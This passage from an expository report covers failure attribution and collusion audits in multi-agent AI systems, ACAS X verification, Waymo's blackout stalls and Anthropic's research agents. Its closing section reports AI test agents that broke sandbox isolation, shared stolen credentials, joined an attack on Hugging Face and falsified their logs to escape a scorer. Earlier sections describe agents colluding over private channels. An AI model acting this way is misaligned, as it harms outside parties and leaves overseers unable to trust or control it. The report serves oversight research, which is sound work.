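4. A second model follows the arrows backwards and forwards from that step and estimates which correction would help the most.

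To make this estimate, the second model predicts what the team would have answered if every step up to step i had been correct. S(i) measures how similar this predicted answer is to the right one, and the benefit credited to step i is S(i) − S(i − 1). The method therefore needs the right answer. It never reruns the team, so the "causes" in the graph are the model's judgements.

In one Who&When log, a team had to find a missing character in a line of code. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and another agent invented a solution at step 12. DCFA correctly chose step 12 after estimating that correcting step 8 or step 9 would not have saved the task.

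DCFA's best scores for finding the step were 53.2 per cent on short logs and 24.1 per cent on long ones. The improvement takes time: about 300 seconds per log, compared with 15 for reading everything at once. Newer models also do much better than GPT-4o without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted several of them to find the faults:

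| Source | Method and model | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Step by step, GPT-4o | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Step by step, GPT-5 | 27.8% | 13.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | DCFA, GPT-5 | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | DCFA, DeepSeek-R1 | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Prompting, Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

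The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others. All the logs come from Who&When, but Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test on only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, half of the full set. If so, 39.3 per cent means 11 of 28 long logs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 58 per cent. The newer models may well read long logs better than DCFA did with older ones, but confirming this would require a test on the same logs. TraceElephant's 30.3 per cent isn't comparable with any of these figures because it comes from different failures, fuller records and a different definition of the decisive step.

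Liao, Zhai and colleagues (October 2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, claimed a further improvement on Who&When of 4.40 percentage points on short logs and 3.45 on long ones. Their method also traces how errors spread, and separately checks for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful action. The gain on the 58 long logs amounts to two more correct answers. They measured this gain against the best earlier method in their own comparison, so it can't simply be added to DCFA's score.

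Some researchers have trained models specifically for this task. One such model, AgenTracer, was trained on about 2,500 labelled failures, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Chen and colleagues tried to rebuild AgenTracer and three other published methods for which they found no working code. They could not match the reported results and left all four out of their comparison.

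Zheng and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple formula that scores each step in a log from a small model's internal activity as it reads the log. On short logs, the probe found the right step 47.6 per cent of the time for one model with 7 billion parameters, whereas the same model never exceeded 14.3 per cent when asked directly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models hold information about faults that they fail to express. But only the probe was trained on labelled failures, so it may partly have learned which kinds of step usually go wrong. That could explain why it reached 36.5 per cent even with a model of half a billion parameters.

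### Checking for a side goal

Failure attribution starts from a wrong answer. But a team can also finish its task while some of its agents favour a goal of their own, in which case no obvious failure prompts an audit. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing the agents' choices with those that would have been best for the whole team.

They set each task up as a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP). It consists of a set of agents, the decisions each agent controls, the options for each decision, and functions that score combinations of options. The team's score is the sum of these functions:

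F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here x is the full set of decisions. The agents first exchange messages about what they know and prefer, then each makes its decisions. A DCOP is simpler than a Dec-POMDP because it has no sequence of changing states. An auditor can therefore calculate the score for a different set of decisions without running the team again.

The team's regret is the best possible score minus the score it achieved. Suppose three agents each choose one of three software tickets, and agents that choose the same ticket earn nothing. Otherwise, they earn the team these points:

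| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The best plan gives ticket 3 to agent 1, ticket 2 to agent 2 and ticket 1 to agent 3, for 5 + 6 + 6 = 17 points. If agents 1 and 2 maximize only their own combined points, agent 1 takes ticket 1 instead. Together they earn 12 points rather than 11, but agent 3 is left with ticket 3 and the team scores 13, so the regret is 4.

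Regret alone doesn't show that anyone had a side goal, because an honest team may also choose badly. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare the results with those of ordinary runs. They also calculate a coalition advantage, which is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the suspected group. For this measure, an agent's regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it earned.

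In the ticket problem, the coalition advantage is zero. Agent 3 could not have earned more by switching, because its teammates had already taken the other tickets. Suppose there were also a fourth ticket, worth 4 points to agent 3 and nothing to the others, and agent 3 ignored it because of a false report that it was closed. Agent 3's regret would be 4 − 1 = 3, its teammates' regret would still be zero, and the coalition advantage would be 3. The measure can thus detect that an agent passed up a better option, but it may miss a group that takes the best options first, so an auditor also needs the team's regret.

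### When messages and actions disagree

Nakamura and colleagues applied these measures to simulated hospitals, software teams and meeting schedules. In their main experiment, they gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with runs in which everyone shared a single public channel. One version kept the agents' ordinary instructions, while another told the pair to maximise their own combined reward. A separate language model read the messages and scored them for signs of collusion from 0 to 5. The counts below are out of 19 models:

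| Instructions to the pair | Coalition advantage rose | Message score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 2 |
| Maximise the pair's reward | 15 | 15 |

With ordinary instructions, most models' actions shifted in the pair's favour, although the messages rarely looked suspicious. The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the channel had no effect and each model's result was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about 32 per cent of the time, and 15 or more about 1 per cent of the time.

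There is a more innocent explanation for the result with ordinary instructions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "unprompted collusion". The private channel gave the pair an extra chance to coordinate as well as secrecy, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two effects. In one message they print, an agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, as a good teammate might.

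Some agents showed the opposite mismatch. They planned in their messages to favour themselves but then often made choices that didn't, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the meeting task, more agents believed a false claim about one participant as more agents repeated it, but the team's overall schedule was less affected. Across the 19 models, the message score and the coalition advantage were only weakly negatively correlated (−0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with the others), and with so few models neither figure is distinguishable from zero. An auditor who read only the messages would have missed some self-serving choices and flagged plans that agents didn't carry out.

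The team's score can also look normal while agents collude. In the hospital task, some groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies pursued their own reward while the team's normalised regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, as in ordinary runs. The coalition advantage was usually positive in these cases. Nakamura and colleagues recommend closer monitoring of agents that control shared resources. They also found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims each significantly reduced collusion.

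These calculations depend on information that an auditor of a real team may not have. The experimenters knew which agents might be working together, could score every possible choice and could divide the team's reward among its members. For a software project or a long research task, nobody can compute the best possible outcome, so the auditor would have to compare the run with ordinary ones.

### From test logs to real ones

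Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failures, so scores on them don't measure how often a method would wrongly identify an agent as at fault when nothing had gone wrong. Suppose a team completes 1,000 runs and 50 of them fail. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound runs would send 45 failed runs and 95 sound runs for attribution. A method that must always name an agent at fault would then name one in each of the 95 sound runs, more than two-thirds of the runs it receives.

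The tests also assume that the log entries are true. In TraceElephant, the recording software ran outside the agents, and in Colosseum, the experimenters could read the private channel. None of these methods checks for false entries, as when the robot in the earlier example records a clear aisle as blocked.

Finally, the traces are short enough for one model to read. Two of TraceElephant's three systems averaged 20.5 and 29.3 language model calls per run, and the longest Who&When logs have 130 steps. The investigators of OpenAI's test agents worked with far longer logs, some of which were falsified.

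## Systems in service: aircraft, robotaxis and production agent teams

In most of the experiments described so far, someone knew the right answer, but the developers of a working system seldom do and may learn of a fault only when users complain. Developers, or researchers working with them, have published accounts of the design of three such systems and what went wrong: ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid a collision; Waymo's robotaxis; and Anthropic's team of research agents.

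### Advice computed before take-off

Large passenger aircraft carry a unit that tracks nearby aircraft and, if there is a risk of collision, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. For decades this unit has been TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which follows a large set of hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table computed in advance. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe how their group at Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts developed the method.

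The planner models an encounter as a Markov decision process with up to 10 million states, which describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. It assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each advisory carries a small penalty, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. Reversing or strengthening an advisory adds further penalties.

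The planner then uses dynamic programming, which starts from the moment of possible collision and works backwards. Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and each step of advice a penalty of 10, and the two aircraft are at the same height with one step to go. Without advice, they stay level with probability 0.8 and otherwise drift one level apart, so the expected penalty is 800. If the unit advises a climb, the pilot gains one level with probability 0.8, two with probability 0.1 and none with probability 0.1, so the expected penalty is 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110. The planner stores the lower value, 110, for that state. Similar calculations give 10 for aircraft one level apart and 0 for aircraft two levels apart.

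With two steps to go, the planner can reuse the stored numbers. If the aircraft are again at the same height, waiting has an expected cost of 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 10 = 90. Advising a climb has an expected cost of 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 110 = 29, so the table entry for this state is "climb". The planner continues backwards without listing whole flight paths. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the real problem has more possible paths than the universe has particles, yet the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

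The calculation is fast because it plans for only one aircraft. It treats the other as part of the surroundings, moving at random with known probabilities. Planning separate policies for both aircraft together would mean solving a Dec-POMDP, with the difficulties described earlier. ACAS X instead leaves coordination until the aircraft are in the air.

### What each aircraft knows

The unit takes new sensor readings once a second. It sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, works out their distance from the time the reply takes, and reads their altitude from the reply. NETALERT, a newsletter from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, confirms that the version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, still measures distance this way. The unit turns the readings into a probability for each possible state and uses these probabilities to look up scores in the table. It then adjusts the scores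 to account for things the table leaves out, such as the ground.

If both aircraft have a TCAS unit, the units exchange short messages to coordinate their advice, so that one pilot is told to climb and the other to descend. But they can't make the pilots follow it. In 2002, two crews over Überlingen, Germany, received TCAS advice, one to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues say TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the other crew, but its rules didn't allow this.

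TCAS assumes that a pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of gravitational acceleration. Engineers later changed its rules to deal with the Überlingen case. The ACAS X planner uses probabilities of different pilot responses, so its table already accounts for some disobedience.

### Checking 648 billion entries

Developers test the logic by simulating large numbers of encounters. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe programs that generate encounters from a statistical model, simulate the aircraft's motion and sensors, and record whether the advice prevented a collision. Such tests can include realistic detail, but they cover only a sample of possible situations.

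Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked every grid point of the table instead. They worked as follows:

1. For each advisory, they derived a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which no near collision can follow if the pilot obeys.
2. They used a theorem-proving program to prove this for a model in which the aircraft move continuously.
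3. They compared the safe regions with the advice in the table.

One part of the table covers 698,819 combinations of horizontal distance, speed and angle, and the other covers 928,125 combinations of relative height, vertical speeds and previous advice. Pairing them gives about 648.6 billion cases. Jeannin and colleagues counted a case as a counterexample only if the table's advice failed their test and some other advice passed. About 2.3 per cent of cases were counterexamples if the pilot took three seconds to respond, and 2.4 per cent if the pilot responded at once.

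In the worst of these, following the advice would cause a near collision that would not otherwise have happened. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher. The second aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the horizontal gap is closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass each other in 20 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, the first aircraft will climb 660 feet in that time and the second will descend 500, so they will pass 560 feet apart.

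The table's advice in this situation is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once climbs only about 68 more feet while levelling off. The other aircraft still descends 500 feet, which leaves a gap of 600 − 500 − 68 = 32 feet.

The main cause of a similar case in the 2015 paper was a poor estimate of how soon the aircraft would meet, and the developers were improving the component that produced the estimate. The ACAS X team had also found the fault in the 2016 example through its own simulations and was correcting it in a later version. Neither paper covers the finished correction.

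In other counterexamples, the table gave too little advice. In one, an aircraft was flying level while another, 1,000 feet above it and 150 feet away horizontally, was descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The table gave no advice, but if the lower aircraft began to climb during the next second, even the strongest advice available afterwards would come too late.

### What the percentages leave out

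Some grid points describe encounters that almost never happen, so a share of 2.3 per cent of cases does not mean a 2.3 per cent chance of a bad outcome. The share also depends on which cases are included in the total. The 2016 paper reports similar numbers of counterexamples, about 15 billion, but in a check that covered only the 196 billion or so cases in which the pilot had no previous advisory. The share of those cases is nearly 8 per cent.

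Many of these counterexamples were also deliberate, because ACAS X often gives mild advice or none at first, to avoid disturbing the pilot, and strengthens it later if necessary. In 2016, Jeannin and colleagues therefore added a more lenient test of whether later advice could still prevent a near collision. Between 32 million and 899 million cases failed, depending on the assumed speed and strength of the pilot's response. The higher figure was 0.14 per cent of the table.

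In one of those failures, both aircraft were descending, with the faster one 300 feet above the slower. The table advised the lower pilot to keep descending. The upper aircraft was descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the strongest descent that ACAS X can request is 2,500, so the lower aircraft could not get away by descending. A climb would have avoided the near collision.

The check found these cases partly because it used a different model from the planner's. A test that repeats the planner's assumptions cannot reveal that they are wrong, and the model-error bound given earlier requires the developer to already know the size of the error. But the second model assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft and assumed that the other aircraft would fly straight. The check also didn't cover the values that ACAS X calculates between grid points, or encounters in which both aircraft have a unit.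 The proof therefore doesn't apply to the part of the system that most resembles a team.

### Watching the system in the air

The European Union (2025) now lets large turbine-powered aeroplanes carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS. Aircraft with ACAS Xa will therefore encounter aircraft with TCAS, just as robots with new and old software met in the earlier example. FlightGlobal reports that ACAS Xa is compatible with the current version of TCAS.

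EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) has sections on monitoring performance in operation and on investigating particular events. One way to monitor performance is to count advisories. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) shows that more TCAS advisories have been reported in Switzerland since 2022 than before. The count alone doesn't show whether air traffic increased, pilots became more likely to report advisories, or the units gave more unnecessary ones.

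Airlines can also use flight data to check whether their pilots obeyed. IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives guidance on this in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*. The check would catch a crew that descended when told to climb, but it would miss the "do not climb" fault, because a pilot who obeyed would pass and still come within 32 feet of another aircraft. To find that fault, an auditor would need the paths of both aircraft and a calculation of what would have happened without the advice.

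### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported up to 130,000 affected customers and described videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Three days later, Waymo explained the problem in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks for remote confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges that the delays added to congestion in some places.

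The rule is reasonable for a single car. If its confidence is low and help is a few seconds away, requesting help is safer than acting on a guess. But each request also lengthens the wait for every car behind it in the queue, and no car can observe that queue.

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how long it took to answer them, but a hypothetical example shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose cars ask for confirmation at one dark signal in ten, and remote staff can answer 60 requests an hour. On a day with a few dark signals, the fleet might cross 20 an hour and send two requests, so hardly any cars wait. During a large power cut, it crosses 700 an hour and sends 70 requests. The queue grows by ten cars an hour, so after three hours 30 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait half an hour.

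A waiting car may also block the road and delay other cars. In this example, the company could stop the queue from growing by having cars ask at 8 per cent of dark signals instead of 10. They would then send 56 requests an hour, which the staff could answer.

Waymo's main announced change should reduce requests in this way. The company is giving every car information about regional power cuts so that the cars can cross dark intersections more decisively. A car's own observations show only that one signal is dark. Information about the power cut explains why, so the car has less need to send a request. In the terms used earlier, Waymo is turning a fact that each car had to infer for itself into common information.

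Fewer confirmation checks could also lead to more mistakes if the checks sometimes corrected a car's decision. Cars with the same software might then make the same mistake all over the city. Waymo doesn't report how often a check changed what a car did, so outsiders cannot judge this risk.

During the power cut, Waymo also paused its service in the area, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It says it will improve its emergency procedures, work with the mayor's team on preparedness plans, and update its training for emergency workers.

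### Testing the whole fleet

A developer who tested one car at one dark signal thousands of times would never have found this problem, because each request would have received a prompt answer. A test of the fleet would have had to include:

- a power cut that puts out many signals at once, instead of failures at random times and places;
- a limited number of people answering requests, with realistic answering times;
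- other traffic, including drivers stuck behind a waiting car and police directing vehicles by hand;
- the order to pull over, and enough safe places to do so.

The developer would also need to measure outcomes such as the longest wait for an answer or the number of cars blocking a lane. The single-car test checks only whether each car crossed safely, so a car that waits 20 minutes and then crosses without an accident passes it.

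Each Waymo car can take its passengers to their destination without help from the other cars, so the fleet is not a team with one task. The cars still affect one another because they share roads and remote support. A planner could model the fleet as a Dec-POMDP, but would have to include the queue in the state and the delays in the reward. Without the queue, the best plan for the model would have the same weakness as the rule for a single car.

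### A lead agent and its researchers

Anthropic's research feature answers questions by searching the web and the user's connected documents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator, which the company calls the lead agent, and subagents that search in parallel. It works as follows:

1. The lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the software cuts off older text beyond 200,000 tokens.
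2. It creates subagents, typically three to five, and gives each a part of the question.
3. Each subagent searches with its own context window and returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines them and either creates more subagents or finishes.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. The company gives neither score. If the highest possible score is 100, the single agent scored at most about 53, since a higher score would put the team above 100.

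The team used far more computation. A team uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2 per cent gain may come from using more tokens, as in the scaling study described earlier. Anthropic accepts this, and argues that dividing the work among several context windows is a practical way to use them.

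The company also agrees with that study about which tasks suit a team. It recommends teams for questions that can be split into independent searches, such as listing the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. It considers teams a poor fit for most coding work, where the parts depend on one another.

### How the research team failed

In early versions, agents created 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with too many updates. Vague instructions caused other faults. When the lead agent passed on little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

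Anthropic dealt with this mainly by rewriting the agents' instructions. The lead agent must now give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. It also has rules for matching the number of agents and tool calls to the task. Finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten subagents.

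At the time of Anthropic's account, some limits came from the system's design. The lead agent waited for a whole group of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another. If one found that the question was based on a mistake, the others still continued until all had reported. One slow subagent could also hold up the whole team.

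Reports can also lose information as they pass through the lead agent. Anthropic suggests that subagents save some results, such as code or data, in external storage and send the lead agent only a reference. An auditor could then compare the final answer with both the original result and the lead agent's summary of it.

Because a run may last a long time, Anthropic avoids updating the software in the middle of one. It keeps the old and new versions running side by side and gradually moves traffic to the new one. It also warns that a small change to the lead agent can unpredictably alter how the subagents behave.

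### Monitoring without reading

Users reported that agents failed to find obvious information, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. Adding tracing to the production system let its engineers find the causes. Anthropic says it also monitors the agents' patterns of decisions and interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations, to protect users' privacy.

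The company doesn't list what it records. Suppose a content-free log includes which agent created which, the name of each tool, the time and length of each call, and any error, but none of the text. An overseer could then detect some of the faults described above much more easily than others:

| Fault | Evidence in a content-free log |
|---|---|
| A tool keeps failing | Error codes |
| One subagent holds up the team | Start and finish times |
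| The agents search endlessly | Many searches in one run |
| The lead agent creates 50 subagents for a simple question | The number of subagents, but not how simple the question was |
| Two subagents do the same research | None, if each simply makes a normal number of searches |
| Agents prefer poor websites | None, unless the log includes web addresses |
| The lead agent leaves out an important finding | None |

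Nian and colleagues' proof implies that more entries of the same kind would not reveal the faults at the bottom of the table. For example, the researcher in the previous section's theme park example makes one search and sends one short message whether it reports $340 or $430.

Content-free logs are better at revealing changes across many runs. Suppose an agent normally gives up after its first failed search in 2 per cent of runs, and an update raises this to 6 per cent. In 1,000 runs, that means about 60 such cases instead of 20, far more than chance would explain. An overseer can detect the change without reading any conversations, but may have to read a few, or run some test questions, to find the cause.

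A developer could also use a secret key to compute a code from each search query, and record the code. Matching codes would show that two subagents had sent exactly the same query, without revealing what it was. But "chip shortage 2025" and "semiconductor supply problems this year" would produce unrelated codes, so this would miss the kind of duplication Anthropic describes unless the subagents used the same words.

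Leaving out the text doesn't remove every privacy risk. For example, the name of a tool that searches only medical records reveals something about the user's question. Monitoring without the text is also a weak defence against an agent that pursues a harmful goal through an ordinary number of searches and messages. For such cases, a developer needs a way to examine the text, such as tests with invented users or access to a conversation with the user's permission.

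### Who noticed

In each of these systems, the designers had assumed something that later proved false:

| System | What the designers assumed | Who noticed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Pilots would follow its advice | Investigators and engineers, after a collision |
| ACAS X during development | The table's estimate of when two aircraft would meet was good enough | Outside researchers and the developers' own testers |
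| Waymo | Remote confirmation would keep up with requests | People in the street, on the day |
| Anthropic's research agents | Short instructions would be enough to divide up the work | Anthropic's engineers, while testing the agents |

The table simplifies Waymo's case, since its staff presumably saw the requests building up. Waymo doesn't say in its account when they noticed or how soon they acted. Anthropic's entry covers only the problem of vague instructions. Human testers also found that the agents preferred websites written to rank highly in searches over more authoritative sources, and users reported the missing information.

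None of the agents could identify the problem by itself. A stalled car's log would show a dark traffic signal, a request and a long wait, but not the other cars in the queue. A subagent that duplicated a teammate's research would have a log of sensible searches. In the "do not climb" example, the unit would have followed its table correctly. To find the problem, someone had to compare several agents' behaviour or check it against an outside standard.

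ACAS X had the clearest standard of the three because a near collision has an exact definition. The researchers could check what the table would advise in any listed situation before a pilot used it. Waymo could have simulated a blackout in advance, but it would have had to anticipate the queue first. Anthropic's engineers could watch agents work on test questions, though no finite set of questions covers everything a user might ask.

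All these accounts come from people with a stake in the systems. Lincoln Laboratory helped design ACAS X, and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which leads its development, paid for Jeannin and colleagues' work. But Jeannin and colleagues published their models and proofs, so other researchers can check the mathematics.

Waymo and Anthropic published much less that outsiders can check. Waymo reports 7,000 successful crossings but not the number of failures, which would be about 70 if 99 per cent of attempts succeeded and nearly 800 if 90 per cent did. Waymo also doesn't say whether a crossing after a long wait counts as a success. Anthropic's account is partly an advertisement for the feature, and its 90.2 per cent figure comes from a test that outsiders cannot repeat.

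The companies' admissions of failure are easier to believe than their success figures, because they had little reason to invent failures. Waymo's statement that its delays added to congestion also agrees with the videos. But a company chooses which failures to describe and may not know about others. An outside investigator with access to the logs could look for the rest, as investigators did with OpenAI's test agents.

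## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can exploit a particular software flaw. Each agent had its own task and score, and OpenAI intended each to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. But about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents also falsified parts of their records.

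Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the weaknesses of their method. OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day in August.

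### A team that nobody designed

These agents had no joint policy, because OpenAI hadn't planned for them to interact. OpenAI's design assumed that an agent's observations depended only on its own actions and sandbox, but in practice one agent's actions could affect what another observed. On 10 July, for example, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, where hundreds of others could read them. An auditor who trusted the design would have read each log separately and could not have explained where the other agents got the credentials.

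The agents had no shared reward, yet some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and suspects that the habit carried over to agents without the tool. In the logs of one training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, became much more common.

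Many agents turned to the board because their tasks were broken. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A monitor could have used a list of the unsolved tasks to choose which agents to watch first.

The agents were also wrong about who could observe them. In their written reasoning, they expected an automated scorer to read their logs and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI used no such scorer. They falsified entries to avoid disqualification.

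### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI's logs, which it calls transcripts, contain one agent's actions, the results it received and its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting. The investigators visited three times, and their data grew as they found gaps in it:

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | How OpenAI chose the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | By searching for signs of the intrusion |
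| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The same set |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | By adding all ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board |

The 285 transcripts were chosen for signs of an intrusion, so they cannot show how common any behaviour was among the other agents. To check how much of the attack the transcripts missed, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack. They found the authors of only three of the 15 among the transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25 per cent of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent. The transcripts therefore left out most of the attack activity.

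The larger set changed the investigators' conclusions. They had thought one name on the board referred to a phase of a project, but it belonged to an agent that assigned work to many others. After the second visit, they still could not judge how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified log entries.

About 87 per cent of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of some 5,900 files, which agents had split to fit the length limit. Counting every entry as a message would overstate the agents' communication by a factor of about 17.

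### Working out when things happened

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct the missing times, although it retrieved exact times for 20 actions as a check.

The investigators looked for entries where an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times of the entries in between by counting them. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:10. But if the agent spent 25 of those 30 minutes waiting at entry 210, entry 220 actually happened at about 14:27.

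To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had another close by. For the 20 actions with exact times from OpenAI, the known times were accurate to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

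The times recorded for the agents' actions are accurate enough to plot activity hour by hour, but not to tell which of two agents acted first when they acted a minute apart. In one transcript, an agent seemed to have falsified an entry before the message board existed, and the investigators suspect an error in the time or order of entries. Messages give firmer evidence of order, as in Lamport's scheme, because a message must be sent before it is received.

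### Who wrote each message

Agents chose their own names on the board, so the name in a message doesn't prove who wrote it. Nineteen agents began to sign messages cryptographically on 13 July, but they signed only 429 messages. To identify who wrote each message, the investigators had to find the transcript containing the action that produced it.

With the full set of transcripts, they drew another 100 random messages, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search for the author of each. The intervals below use Wilson's method for proportions:

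| Result | Messages | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Found the exact action | 93 | 86.3 to 96.6 per cent |
| Found the author, with or without the exact action | 99 | 94.6 to 99.8 per cent |
| Found neither | 1 | 0.2 to 5.4 per cent |

The middle row includes six messages for which the investigators identified the author but didn't find the action. Their detailed breakdown lists seven, which would bring the total to 101, so one of the counts is probably off by one.

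From this sample, Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 per cent of it. Both estimates are plausible, but a sample of 100 is too small to establish "well over 95 per cent" by itself. The search could also have missed authors or matched the wrong ones. In the earlier sample, OpenAI's second search found twice as many authors as the first.

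Some actions were missing because transcripts ended early. Others were missing because a sandbox reset had returned the agent's memory to an earlier point and removed its recent actions from the transcript. Messages the agent had already sent stayed on the board, which therefore held evidence missing from both its memory and its transcript. One agent found messages there that it had apparently written but had no record of sending.

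The estimates apply only to the main board. Agents also left messages elsewhere on the same internal service and on outside websites. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the messages on the internal service. The investigators found this consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully.

Agents may also have changed the board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the computers that ran it. The investigators found attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful ones. They had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents would have had the best opportunity to change it.

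### Falsified entries

The investigators found clear evidence of falsified entries in 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. This is a minimum, because their search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around half under a looser definition.

All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. More skilful falsification might leave no sign, but they think it unlikely that the agents managed this, because they would then have expected to find cases of intermediate skill too. That reasoning holds up if the agents improved step by step and left their failures in the record, but it is weaker if a few agents quickly found a much better method. A tamper-evident log would not have resolved this question, because the entries were false when they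 were first written.

The investigators found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, which seems to contradict OpenAI's own report. That report acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The graders and monitors may receive a different record, or OpenAI may have been describing different runs. Neither report resolves the conflict, which matters because OpenAI now relies on such monitors to detect future incidents.

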